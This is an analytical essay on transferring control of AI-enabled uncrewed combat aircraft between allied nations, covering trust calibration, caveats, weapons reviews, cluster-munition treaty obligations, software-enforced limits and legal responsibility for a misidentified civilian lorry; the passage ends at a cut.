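People who work with a machine for long enough learn when to rely on it. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* calls the goal calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches what the system can do in the circumstances. Pilots who trust a system too much monitor it less and intervene late, while those who trust it too little stop using it or do unnecessary work. Training and previous experience affect trust, and a receiving unit may have little of either.

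Distance adds to the difficulty. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* notes that a remote supervisor has to rely more on the autonomous system because they have limited information and context. C's pilot may have to rely heavily on A's aircraft without having learned when to trust it. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined how trust formed and faded over more than 200 hours of Canadian test flights between 2021 and 2023. A receiving crew would have to develop trust in a small fraction of that time.

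One of the few experiments on military personnel took place at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, the cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

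In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. This suggests that military education can reduce excessive trust, though the two groups differed in other ways and took part three years apart.

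Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45% of rounds, which they count as aversion to algorithms. That figure probably overstates distrust. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the 516 rounds they count for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the count includes advice that matched the first answer, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and changed nothing would count as having rejected its advice. The researchers also caution that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the system.

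The most important finding for transfers is that cadets responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. The researchers told them either that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training under these conditions, or that testing and training were still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they thought testing was complete and 4.6% when they thought it was not. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of good calibration, and outside the laboratory such a response would often be sensible. But in the experiment, what cadets were told about testing had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An owner's assurance that its aircraft is "fully tested" could raise a receiving crew's trust in the same way, even if the tests took place in a region unlike the one where the crew will fly.

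Good early performance can also lead a crew to trust a system too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. C's squadron might be less alert after seeing ten flawless flights in A's demonstration than after seeing a few mistakes. Crews can also trust a system too little. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

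A machine could show its new controller a confidence score for each result. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports two rounds of an experiment in which an image classifier learned to assess its own reliability. Trust rose by about 34% in the first round and 52% in the second, and people were less likely to rely on the classifier too much or too little. Earlier research had found that a simple confidence score did not increase trust. The learned scores seem to have done so because they matched the machine's accuracy more closely. They may not match it as closely in a new region, because the self-assessment is also learned from training data.

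Most studies of mid-task takeovers involve a person taking control from the machine itself. In the simulator study *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), each participant supervised two uncrewed ground vehicles. Some obstacles needed no help, some let the participant drive to save time, and some required the participant to drive. Participants also had to flag yellow vehicles and complete a second, distracting task. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) used a more realistic setting, a sea trial in which five people overrode a real autonomous vessel. The researchers asked them to imagine being responsible for ten ferries from an onshore control centre, and to watch or take over when a vessel detected something unusual. Five people can help designers find faults in a display, but they are far too few to show how often a takeover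 would fail.

None of these experiments tested a handover of a machine between crews or between nations. Such work may exist, since Kahn and colleagues cite a 2026 US Air Force article on human-machine teaming in battle management "across borders". A useful experiment would have one group train with a system and then hand it to a second group that had received only a briefing. The experimenters would then introduce a fault that the first group had learned to recognise.

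### What partners may be unable to share

B could close much of the gap by giving C some of its training data, details of the retrained model and a list of known failures. But B may be unwilling to share these, or may not have the right to.

Security classification is the most obvious barrier. Training images can reveal how much a sensor can see and where it has flown. A list of known failures is even more sensitive, because an enemy with it would know how to deceive the aircraft. Stein and colleagues could publish their scores for foliage and netting because they worked with public photographs and open models. An enemy with the same scores for an operational detector would know which covering to use. B may therefore be least willing to share the information that C's pilot most needs.

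Even when B wants to help, its engineers may need an export licence before they can explain the model to C's squadron, because governments commonly restrict technical data as well as hardware. Approval for C to operate A's aircraft may not cover sharing the model's parameters or training images with C. Getting permission can also take longer than the operation itself.

Suppliers may own much of the relevant material. DoD instructs its programme managers to ensure that testers have the developer's datasets, the trained models and the rights to use them. It also wants testers to influence contracts to get access to a model's design, parameters and training methods. If the American government has to arrange such access for its own testers, an ally cannot assume it will have the same access. A contract may let A's testers examine a model without letting A show it to anyone else. On a CCA, A may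 need permission from more than one supplier.

Some secrecy makes tests more reliable. DoD requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to do well on it. In the three-nation example, B is a developer, so A would have good reason to withhold its test images from B, even if they are close allies.

It is unclear how often these barriers stop partners in practice. The AUKUS trials show that close allies can exchange models when they prepare for it, though a trial may need less sensitive data than a war. Partners can also share a model card instead of the model itself. DoD already requires these short documents, which describe a model's intended uses, limitations and performance under various conditions. Even without the training data, a card would let C's intelligence staff estimate how reliable an alert is in their area. C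 could also run its own images through the model without seeing how it works, which is one form of the joint testing that allies have proposed.

### When the new controller needs to know less

There is a good argument that AI can make handovers easier. If an aircraft manages its own engine and accepts tasks, a new controller could not repeat the lever mistake at Nogales. The controller also wouldn't need to learn the aircraft's stall speed or how it handles in a crosswind, as a pilot flying it remotely by hand would.

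*GURU* (2026) describes the CODE programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without communications or GPS. At the time, military uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator each. Another DARPA programme considered teams of up to 250 robots, far more than anyone could hand over one by one. In such a team, the human sets the purpose and limits of the mission, authorises important actions and deals with exceptions, while the machines do the rest. A new commander would mainly need to learn the mission, which officers already know how to brief.

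This argument depends on the machine being as reliable in its new setting as it was in tests. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen warns of the gap between demonstrations under ideal conditions and real use. He compares military AI with self-driving cars, which struggled with unusual events on ordinary roads after companies had tested them mostly in sunny parts of the United States. The new controller must also be able to see which task and limits are in force, and correct mistakes before they do serious harm. Even a reliable machine can be demanding to control if it keeps changing its plan. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) cites research in which frequent automated replanning increased operators' workload.

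Whether these conditions hold depends on what the software does. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and that debates should name the particular system and its use. Navigation software probably meets the conditions most often. A new controller can see on a map whether the aircraft is following its route, and can usually order it to climb or turn back if it is not. A short briefing may be enough if it covers known problems such as GPS jamming in the area.

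Decision-support tools sort information or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person, which helps if that person has time to check the recommendation against other evidence. But the base-rate problem in the detector example applies fully to these tools, and a new user may also inherit the previous user's settings. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from many sensors and, according to the company, notifies users when conditions they have set occur. An officer who took over such a tool without reviewing those conditions might assume that no notifications meant nothing was happening.

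Mistakes are hardest to correct with weapons, though AI is not the only source of the difficulty. Schraagen points to the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic ship-defence guns developed in the 1970s without AI. Once a crew activates them, they fire at objects that match set criteria, such as angle of approach and speed, including friendly ones. A relieving officer can at least read the limits on the settings and ask why the last crew chose them. With a learned model that recognises targets, the officer can read the alert threshold but not which features lead the model to label something a launcher. C's pilot could therefore reasonably let A's aircraft navigate itself to the valley after a short briefing, but should not rely on its target recognition for an attack without results from tests of the current version in similar terrain.

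## How can the owning nation's limits follow the machine?

Nation A could make that precaution a condition of the transfer and forbid attacks on vehicles unless somebody has tested the current recognition model in similar terrain. The condition would bind C's pilot, but it would work only if the pilot knew about it and remembered it in combat, or if A could enforce it after its own crew had handed over control of the aircraft. Coalitions have mostly relied on people knowing the limits, because the troops a nation lends normally bring their national orders with them.

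### Caveats and rules of engagement

The North Atlantic Council authorises the rules of engagement for a NATO operation when it approves the operational plan. Commanders at any level can request a change through their chain of command, but only the Council can authorise one. A pilot who discovers in flight that the rules are poorly suited to an uncrewed aircraft still has to follow them.

National law can narrow these common rules. Every contingent is subject to its own country's law on the use of force, so governments issue caveats, along with "amplifying instructions" on how their troops should apply a rule. NATO wants early notice of both, and certifying a contingent before an operation includes a check for caveats. NATO also warns that political will fluctuates and that nations may introduce caveats later. A's parliament may therefore make a decision in May that conflicts with a condition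 A's technicians loaded into the aircraft in March.

Nations differ, for example, on self-defence. NATO's rules do not limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves, but some members do not allow deadly force to protect property, which includes uncrewed aircraft. If C is one of those members and a crewed fighter attacks A's uncrewed aircraft, C's pilot may have no right to shoot the attacker down to save the machine, although the same shot would be lawful if a wingman were in danger. This matters most in a crisis short of war, because the rules usually permit attacks on enemy fighters once fighting has begun.

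A transfer between nations combines two sets of restrictions. A's caveats apply to the aircraft and C's law applies to the pilot, so the pilot may do only what both, and the operation's rules, permit. Suppose A bars attacks within ten kilometres of a border, and C bars attacks on vehicles at night unless two sensors agree. The aircraft can then do less than it could under either nation alone. Before delegating control, the air commander should check that the combined restrictions still allow the task.

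### Caveats in Afghanistan

NATO led the international force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014, and caveats caused problems for it during much of that time. Some governments kept their troops in one region, while others restricted night operations or offensive missions.

The closest parallel to an aircraft on loan is the German Tornado reconnaissance aircraft that arrived in Afghanistan in 2007. The German parliament sent them to take pictures across the country, not to provide close air support. It also expected restraint in passing the pictures to Operation Enduring Freedom, the separate American-led campaign against terrorism. That last limit applied to the pictures even after the aircraft had landed. Germany could enforce it because German crews flew the aircraft and German analysts handled the pictures. If an allied pilot controls the aircraft and its pictures go straight to the pilot's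 own network, the owner can no longer enforce the limit that way.

In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman compared how governments controlled their contingents. They found that coalition governments tended to impose tighter restrictions, because several parties had to agree on the mission. Under presidents and single-party governments, more depended on the individual leader. Governments also controlled their contingents in less visible ways, such as choosing a cautious commander, requiring a call home before certain operations, or giving an officer a "red card", the right to refuse an order from the military coalition.

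Their work explains where restrictions come from better than it measures how much they hamper operations, and it concerns contingents of people. For uncrewed aircraft, the less visible methods may matter most. A government that trusts its colonel on the spot can leave a caveat vague and let the colonel interpret it. If no colonel accompanies the aircraft, the government would have to write down in advance much of what it used to leave to judgement, and it might well make the limits too tight as a precaution.

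### Does A's weapons review cover C's use?

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The test includes any rule "applicable to" that state, so A's lawyers assess what A may do. If C has joined a treaty that A has not, A's approval does not establish that C may use the weapon.

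The text does not settle whether C must carry out a review when it only borrows the aircraft for an hour. The stronger reading seems to be that it must, because an air force that trains its pilots to direct allied armed aircraft has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, whoever owns the aircraft. Against this, C acquires nothing, and a separate review for each flight would be absurd. But a review would be workable if C assessed the practice once, before any operation.

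The setting matters more for a recognition model than for older weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its commentary on the Protocol, ties the review to a weapon's normal or expected use and does not require states to foresee every misuse. A rifle's expected use varies little from one country to another, but a recognition model's includes the terrain, the types of vehicle present and how common real targets are. If A's lawyers relied on error rates from a desert front line, their conclusion may not hold for C's flight over a wooded rear area.

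B's retraining may also require a new weapons review. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, a state must review an existing weapon if it modifies the weapon in a way that alters its function. An update that only helps the aircraft find shorter routes probably wouldn't require a review, but one that changes which objects it labels as targets probably would. B knows what it changed and, as the developer of the update, may have to review it. A needs to learn enough from B to decide whether A's earlier approval still stands.

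C could still save time by using A's evidence. The Pentagon adopted a similar approach for counter-drone weapons in September 2026. Under its memorandum, once a system passes a safety review, American services accept the result for the same configuration and use until a significant change introduces a new danger. They also share completed legal reviews, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

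The memorandum covers only American organisations, which share one legal system. Allies could copy the approach if they added a comparison of their treaties and national laws. In the three-nation example, C would still need the review, because B has changed the configuration and C is changing the use case, and either change could create a new risk.

### Treaties that bind only some allies

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, is the best precedent for allies that fight together under different bans. Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which don't explode at first and injure civilians later. The convention bans using, producing, stockpiling and transferring them, and also bans helping anyone else do so. Britain and Australia have joined but the United States has not, so the AUKUS partners are divided. Members can also leave, as Lithuania did in March 2025.

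The third paragraph of Article 21 lets members cooperate militarily with non-members that might do things the convention bans. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not itself use, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. Members must also make their best efforts to discourage others from using them.

Suppose nation A has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, nation C has, and A's aircraft is carrying cluster munitions. If C's pilot releases them, C has used them and Article 21 offers no protection. If C's pilot steers the aircraft but A's crew keeps control of the weapons, C can argue that it is only cooperating with a non-member. That argument is weaker if the pilot steers the aircraft to the release point so that A's crew can release the munitions. C's compliance with the treaty could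 therefore depend on whether A hands over control of the weapons as well as the aircraft's movement.

Members disagree about how much Article 21 permits. On a narrow reading, they may join operations with non-members, but the ban on assistance still applies in full. Canada's more permissive 2014 law lets Canadian officers in combined operations direct an activity that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. Two members could therefore give their pilots different instructions under the same article.

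A ban on cluster munitions is easier to check than a limit on software, because ground crews can see what they have loaded but not which recognition model an aircraft is running. If some allies accepted a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, they would need an equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions that defines who "uses" a weapon when one nation owns it, another sets its task and the software picks the target.

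### American approval rules

The United States publishes unusually detailed national rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so before fielding. Exemptions include certain supervised defensive systems and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably cover jamming a radar.

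It is unclear whether the 2023 edition is still in force. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no report of the update's publication is apparent.

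The 2023 edition requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those covered by the earlier approval. If A were the United States, either B's retraining or C's new area could trigger this review. However, whether a difference is substantial is a matter of judgement, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

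The directive mentions other countries mainly in connection with exports, requiring international sales or transfers to follow existing rules on technology security and foreign disclosure. "Transfers" seems to mean giving another country the weapon or its technology. No provision covers letting an ally direct a weapon that the United States still owns.

The directive also applies only to American defence organisations, so it would not bind C's pilot. It would still bind the American commander who lent the aircraft, who has to use such weapons in ways consistent with their testing, operator training and approval. Lending one to a pilot who has never trained on it would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The owning service must also monitor whether changes in the design or the operating environment require more tests. During a loan, it would need reports from C on where and how the aircraft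 flew.

The wording of C's orders could matter as well. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks can count as a target selected by an operator, but a type of tank cannot. If C's pilot orders the aircraft to attack two launchers on the display, the pilot has selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any launcher in the valley, the software selects them. An American commander might need specific approval for the second order but not the first, and C's pilot could easily give the second without knowing that the directive treats them differently.

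Some evidence suggests that the monitoring is weak even without a loan. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI. But an owner that does not monitor its own use is unlikely to notice when an ally's use goes beyond what the owner approved.

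Allies may also struggle to find out what the Pentagon has approved. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Unless officials share more in private, C cannot tell whether a planned task falls within the approval.

Changes in American policy could also widen the differences between allies. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An ally whose caveat requires a person to initiate every attack would want that assurance in writing before putting an aircraft under American control.

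Host countries can apply stronger pressure. In a letter to the defence secretary about the rewrite, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an incident with an autonomous weapon could lead another country to restrict American access, basing or overflight. Such restrictions would punish a breach effectively but come too late to prevent it.

### Keeping a limit in force after the handover

The owning nation can enforce its limits during a mission in several ways, which differ most in what happens when the data link fails or the crew has little time.

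| Means | If the link fails | If time is short |
|---|---|---|
| National officer with a veto | Nobody can consult the officer, so the allies need a rule on whether silence means yes or no | Covers only actions the officer cleared beforehand |
| Owner keeps weapon release | The weapons should stay locked, even if the other pilot can still steer | The target may escape while the owner's crew checks it |
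| Owner keeps full control and supports on request | The aircraft follows its owner's recovery plan and the other pilot loses its help | The request takes time to explain and carry out |
| Place and target limits in software | They still apply, if position and stored data are accurate | No delay, but no exceptions for unforeseen cases |
| Expiry time | It still applies | No delay, but permission may run out during an attack |
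| Recall by the owner | It may never reach the aircraft | The owner may notice the problem too late |

The national veto has the longest track record. In June 1999, the British general Mike Jackson, who commanded NATO's force in Kosovo, refused an order to block the runways at Pristina airport against Russian reinforcements. The order came from NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark. The British government backed Jackson, and his troops did not carry it out. National officers can therefore stop even a very senior commander, at least when there is time to consult their government.

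For A's aircraft, the officer would probably sit in the air operations centre and see a request to attack a launcher at certain coordinates. Unless the request included the model version and its test results, the officer would have no more reason than C's pilot to doubt the label. Over Iraq in 1994, the officer who might have stopped the fighters was following events but did not realise in time that he needed to act. A veto is most useful before take-off, when the officer can rule out whole types of task.

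#### Movement for one nation, weapons for the other

If A's crew keeps control of the weapons, C can move the aircraft to where it is needed while A still decides on each shot. NATO's messages allow this split if A's module rejects any request from C's station for control of the weapons. The aircraft also needs links to both stations at once, possibly through a relay, which can itself fail.

A second approval improves safety only if the second crew knows something the first does not. If A's crew sees the same image and label as C's pilot, it will probably make the same mistake. If it has a sharper image, analysts or a list of the model's known errors, it may well catch the mistake. A crew has time to use those advantages when the target is a bridge or a parked vehicle. In a fight between aircraft, the chance to fire has usually gone by the time A's crew understands the situation.

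Keeping the weapons also does not enforce A's limits on movement. Without firing a shot, C's pilot could fly the aircraft across a border that A had ruled out crossing.

#### Support without a handover

A could also keep control of the whole aircraft and carry out C's requests. NATO has a formal arrangement for this between commanders of equal standing, one "supported" and the other "supporting". A common superior sets the purpose, desired effect, area, available means and duration. The supported commander then asks for help and directs the effort in general terms. The supporting commander may have considerable freedom in how to provide that help, but must explain the limits on what the force can do. If the two cannot agree, the superior decides.

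Under this arrangement, C's pilot would ask for a radar to be jammed at a certain time, and A's crew would jam it. The crew already knows A's caveats and has trained with the aircraft. There is no handover to go wrong, and the weapons stay with the nation that reviewed them. Close air support already works much the same way, with a controller on the ground describing the target and a pilot from another unit flying the attack.

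NATO designed the arrangement for headquarters, with planning boards, liaison teams and sometimes signed technical agreements. Two crews in flight would need a much shorter version, with the superior's directive settled before take-off and a few agreed types of request. A's crew also needs a good link and enough time to respond, and it may lack these when handing the aircraft to a nearby pilot is attractive. When A's crew has both, support should be the default, because a handover would add risk for little gain.

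#### Limits written into software

Geographic limits are the easiest to automate, but even they need a margin. An aircraft flying straight at a border at 250 metres per second needs about 3.7 kilometres to turn parallel to it in a level turn with a 60-degree bank. (The radius of the turn is *v*²/(*g* tan φ), where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravity and φ is the angle of bank.) If detecting the problem and starting the turn take two seconds, the software has to act about 4.2 kilometres before the border. The owning nation also has to specify whether the limit applies to the aircraft, its weapons or its sensors, because an aircraft that stays on one side of a river can still fire a missile across it.

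Restrictions on targets are less robust when they depend on the recognition model. Suppose A permits attacks only on objects that the software labels "launcher" with a score above 0.9. After B retrains the model, a different set of objects may pass that test, even though the rule is the same. Retraining does not affect limits on coordinates, time or the number of weapons. A should therefore prefer limits that the aircraft can check without the model, and after each update it should treat any rule that uses the model's labels as a new rule.

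Software also applies a limit when its author would have made an exception. If an enemy shoots at C's troops from inside a no-fire zone, the software will stop the aircraft from firing back. A could let C's pilot override the lock in self-defence, but then the lock would not restrain pilots when they are most likely to make mistakes. A could instead let the pilot override some limits, such as the buffer around a zone, but never others, such as the ban on striking a hospital. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it for attacks, but a pilot who borrowed the aircraft a few minutes earlier should not be the one to decide whether it has.

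#### Expiry and recall

An expiry time takes effect even if the link fails, so it is a useful backup to recall. A could set one for the whole loan or use short permissions that its station keeps renewing. Suppose the aircraft may fire only while it holds a ten-minute permission, which A's station renews every minute. If A wants to stop the aircraft from firing after the link has failed, it has to wait up to ten minutes. But an enemy can also disarm the aircraft by jamming the link for ten minutes. A longer permission means the enemy has to jam the link for longer, but A also has to wait longer, so the right length depends on which danger is greater on that mission.

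When the authorization to fire expires, the aircraft should block new shots but keep its flight controls working. Similarly, the American directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or obtain further operator input. A missile may be impossible to control after launch.

To recall the aircraft, A has to withdraw its authority through the coalition headquarters and take back control through its own station. C's station can still be controlling the aircraft after A has withdrawn its authority. If A's station overrides C's before anyone has told C's pilot, the pilot can lose an escort in the middle of a fight without warning. The allies should agree beforehand on the order of these steps, including a spoken warning to the pilot unless there is immediate danger.

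### Which rules can software measure?

Anderson (2025) argues in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* that measurable limits are more common than they seem. Anderson, a U.S. Air Force colonel at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, points out that NATO's rules of engagement already include geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of collateral damage. He thinks rules must be codified in this way before anyone can test whether an autonomous aircraft obeys them.

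He is right about testing. Engineers can send an aircraft towards a boundary a thousand times in simulation and count the violations, and A could give C the results. But his four examples depend on outside information to different degrees, and other rules depend on judgement.

| Rule | What software can check | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Safe zone | Whether the aim point is inside a boundary | A new boundary when the situation changes |
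| Sensitive target list | Whether the aim point matches a listed site | Sites missing from the list, and protected objects that move, such as ambulances |
| Safe distance | The distance to friendly troops whose position it has | The position of troops who have not reported it |
| Collateral damage estimate | Expected harm, based on the weapon and stored data | Whether the data reflect who is there today |
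| Proportionality | Whether the estimate exceeds a set number | Whether the military advantage justifies the harm |
| Protection of people who surrender | Some visible signals, if the model recognises them | What an ambiguous gesture means in the circumstances |

Proportionality is the hardest to measure. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A collateral damage estimate covers only the harm. No common unit exists for comparing a civilian death with a destroyed launcher, and the value of destroying the launcher depends on the rest of the battle.

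Suppose the software estimates that an attack on a launcher beside a road would kill two civilians. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded base, a commander might reasonably judge the attack lawful. If it has broken down and is waiting for a tow, the same attack would be much harder to justify. The camera image and the estimate could be identical in both cases.

A transfer can also split this judgement between nations. A's software estimates the harm, while C's pilot or the air commander knows what the attack would achieve. A proper judgement requires both pieces of information, and the pilot also needs to know how reliable the estimate is.

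A could replace the judgement with a numerical limit, for instance by forbidding any attack with estimated civilian deaths above zero. Software can enforce that limit, and it may be a sensible caveat for a borrowed aircraft, but it would block some lawful attacks. A higher limit would allow some unlawful ones, since even one expected death can be excessive if the target has little military value. Someone would still have to apply the legal rule to every attack the limit allows.

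The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not say how much doubt is enough. An engineer therefore has to choose a threshold for the model's score. Where targets are rarer, a person with the same score can be less likely to be a target, so a threshold that suits A's front line may be too low for C's rear area.

### The lorry again

Several of these limits would not protect the lorry that B's retrained model misidentifies as a launcher. The lorry is inside the permitted area, the permission has not expired and no list of sensitive sites includes it. A rule that allows attacks only on launchers fails too, because the software has classified the lorry as one. The collateral damage estimate will also be wrong if it counts the lorry's occupants as enemy soldiers because of that classification.

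A could do more by tying permission to the model version. The aircraft would lock its weapons against ground vehicles unless it was running a version that A had approved with a digital signature. C's pilot could still fly the aircraft, search the valley and look at the lorry, but could not use the aircraft to attack it. The lock works without a data link or any judgement under pressure. But it depends on A having good reasons for signing, and it would not make the lorry any safer if A signed every version that had passed B's tests.

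For ground targets, A should also keep weapon release or offer support on request, provided its crew has analysts or better images. There are often a few minutes to take a second look at a vehicle. If the new threat is a group of enemy fighters, C's pilot probably needs control of the weapons, because A's crew could not respond fast enough. Before take-off, A and C would have to agree on that exception, and C's lawyers would have to review the practice.

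C's pilot also has to know about every lock before accepting the aircraft. A pilot who flies towards an enemy relying on a missile that will not fire is in more danger than one who never had the aircraft. Under NATO's standard, a station can query which commands an aircraft supports before taking control. A's module could use the replies to mark locked weapons as unavailable, and A's crew could explain the reasons by radio before releasing the aircraft.

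## Who answers for harm after control has passed?

Suppose A sets none of those limits and lets C's pilot control the weapons as well as the aircraft's movements. Over the valley, the model that B retrained labels a lorry as a missile launcher. The pilot looks at the display and approves an attack, which kills the driver and a passenger, both civilians. B's engineers might have predicted the mistake. A knew only that the new version had passed B's tests, and the pilot did not know even that.

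Criminal law and the law of state responsibility treat this strike differently. A criminal court tries individuals, and a conviction for a war crime depends largely on what the accused knew and intended. A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, which often requires no proof of what any officer knew or intended. One court could therefore acquit the pilot while another ordered C to pay compensation.

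### Pilots, commanders and engineers

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. C's pilot intended to hit a launcher, so on these facts the pilot almost certainly did not commit this crime.

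The answer is less clear if the pilot knew how unreliable the alerts were. In the earlier example of a rear area, about four alerts in five were wrong, so a pilot who attacked on an alert alone would usually hit the wrong object. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, it accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The ICC's judges have read Article 30 more strictly and generally required the accused to be virtually certain of the result. The same pilot might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's. Britain and Australia have joined the ICC and the United States has not, so allies also differ on whether the court has jurisdiction over their forces.

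The closest precedent is a 2009 strike in which an officer from one country directed another country's aircraft. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz in Afghanistan, called on two American fighter jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. An informant had told his staff that only insurgents were at the site. The American pilots suggested first flying low over the crowd to scatter it, but Klein declined. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that no civilians were there, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found no fault with their investigation. The informant played much the same role in Klein's decision as B's model does in the present case.

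Military discipline is more likely than a war crimes trial. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz that they had mistaken for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a war crime. If C's pilot was careless, only C could discipline the pilot, because no transfer of authority gives A or a NATO commander that power.

#### Command responsibility

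A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes without having ordered them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report them. The Yugoslavia tribunal defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. This is a question of fact, so an order transferring tactical control does not by itself determine who had effective control.

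The NATO air commander cannot punish C's pilot, but can cancel the flight and report the pilot to C's authorities, and those powers may be enough to meet the test. C's squadron commander meets it more easily. However, neither commander is likely to be guilty here, because Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. If the pilot made an honest mistake, there was no such crime. The aircraft cannot have committed one either, because a machine has no state of mind and is not legally a subordinate.

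The commander's own knowledge can still change the case. Suppose the aircraft hits two lorries in two days, and the air commander reads both reports but sends it out again on the third day with the same model and orders. The commander is now personally taking a known risk, and a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that the pilot had committed a crime. Even then, the ICC's strict standard of intent might prevent a conviction.

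#### Those who approved or changed the system

The case for charging the official in A who accepted the new model, or the engineers in B who trained it, with a war crime is even weaker. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and there must still have been a crime to help with. An engineer who trained the model on too few images of lorries was at worst negligent.

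Even a manager in B who knew about the lorries and removed the warning from the note to A would probably still lack the purpose that the statute requires, but national law may cover negligent killing or false certification. Prosecutors in C would need B's help to bring such a case, since both the manager and the evidence are in B.

### Which state the strike belongs to

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of that state. "Organ" covers any person or body with that status under the state's own law. This includes members of its armed forces, so the pilot's decision to attack is an act of C.

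That remains true even if the pilot disobeyed orders. Article 7 attributes an organ's official conduct to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. If A had forbidden attacks on vehicles and C's pilot attacked one anyway, C could not disown the strike by citing A's caveat.

C is responsible only if the strike also broke an obligation. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. C would argue that its pilot checked everything that could be checked from the cockpit, and lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. But C also acts through its staff officers. If they could have obtained B's error rates by asking the day before, the case against C is stronger than any based on the pilot's actions, because C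 had a feasible way to prevent the strike and did not use it.

### A machine lent without its crew

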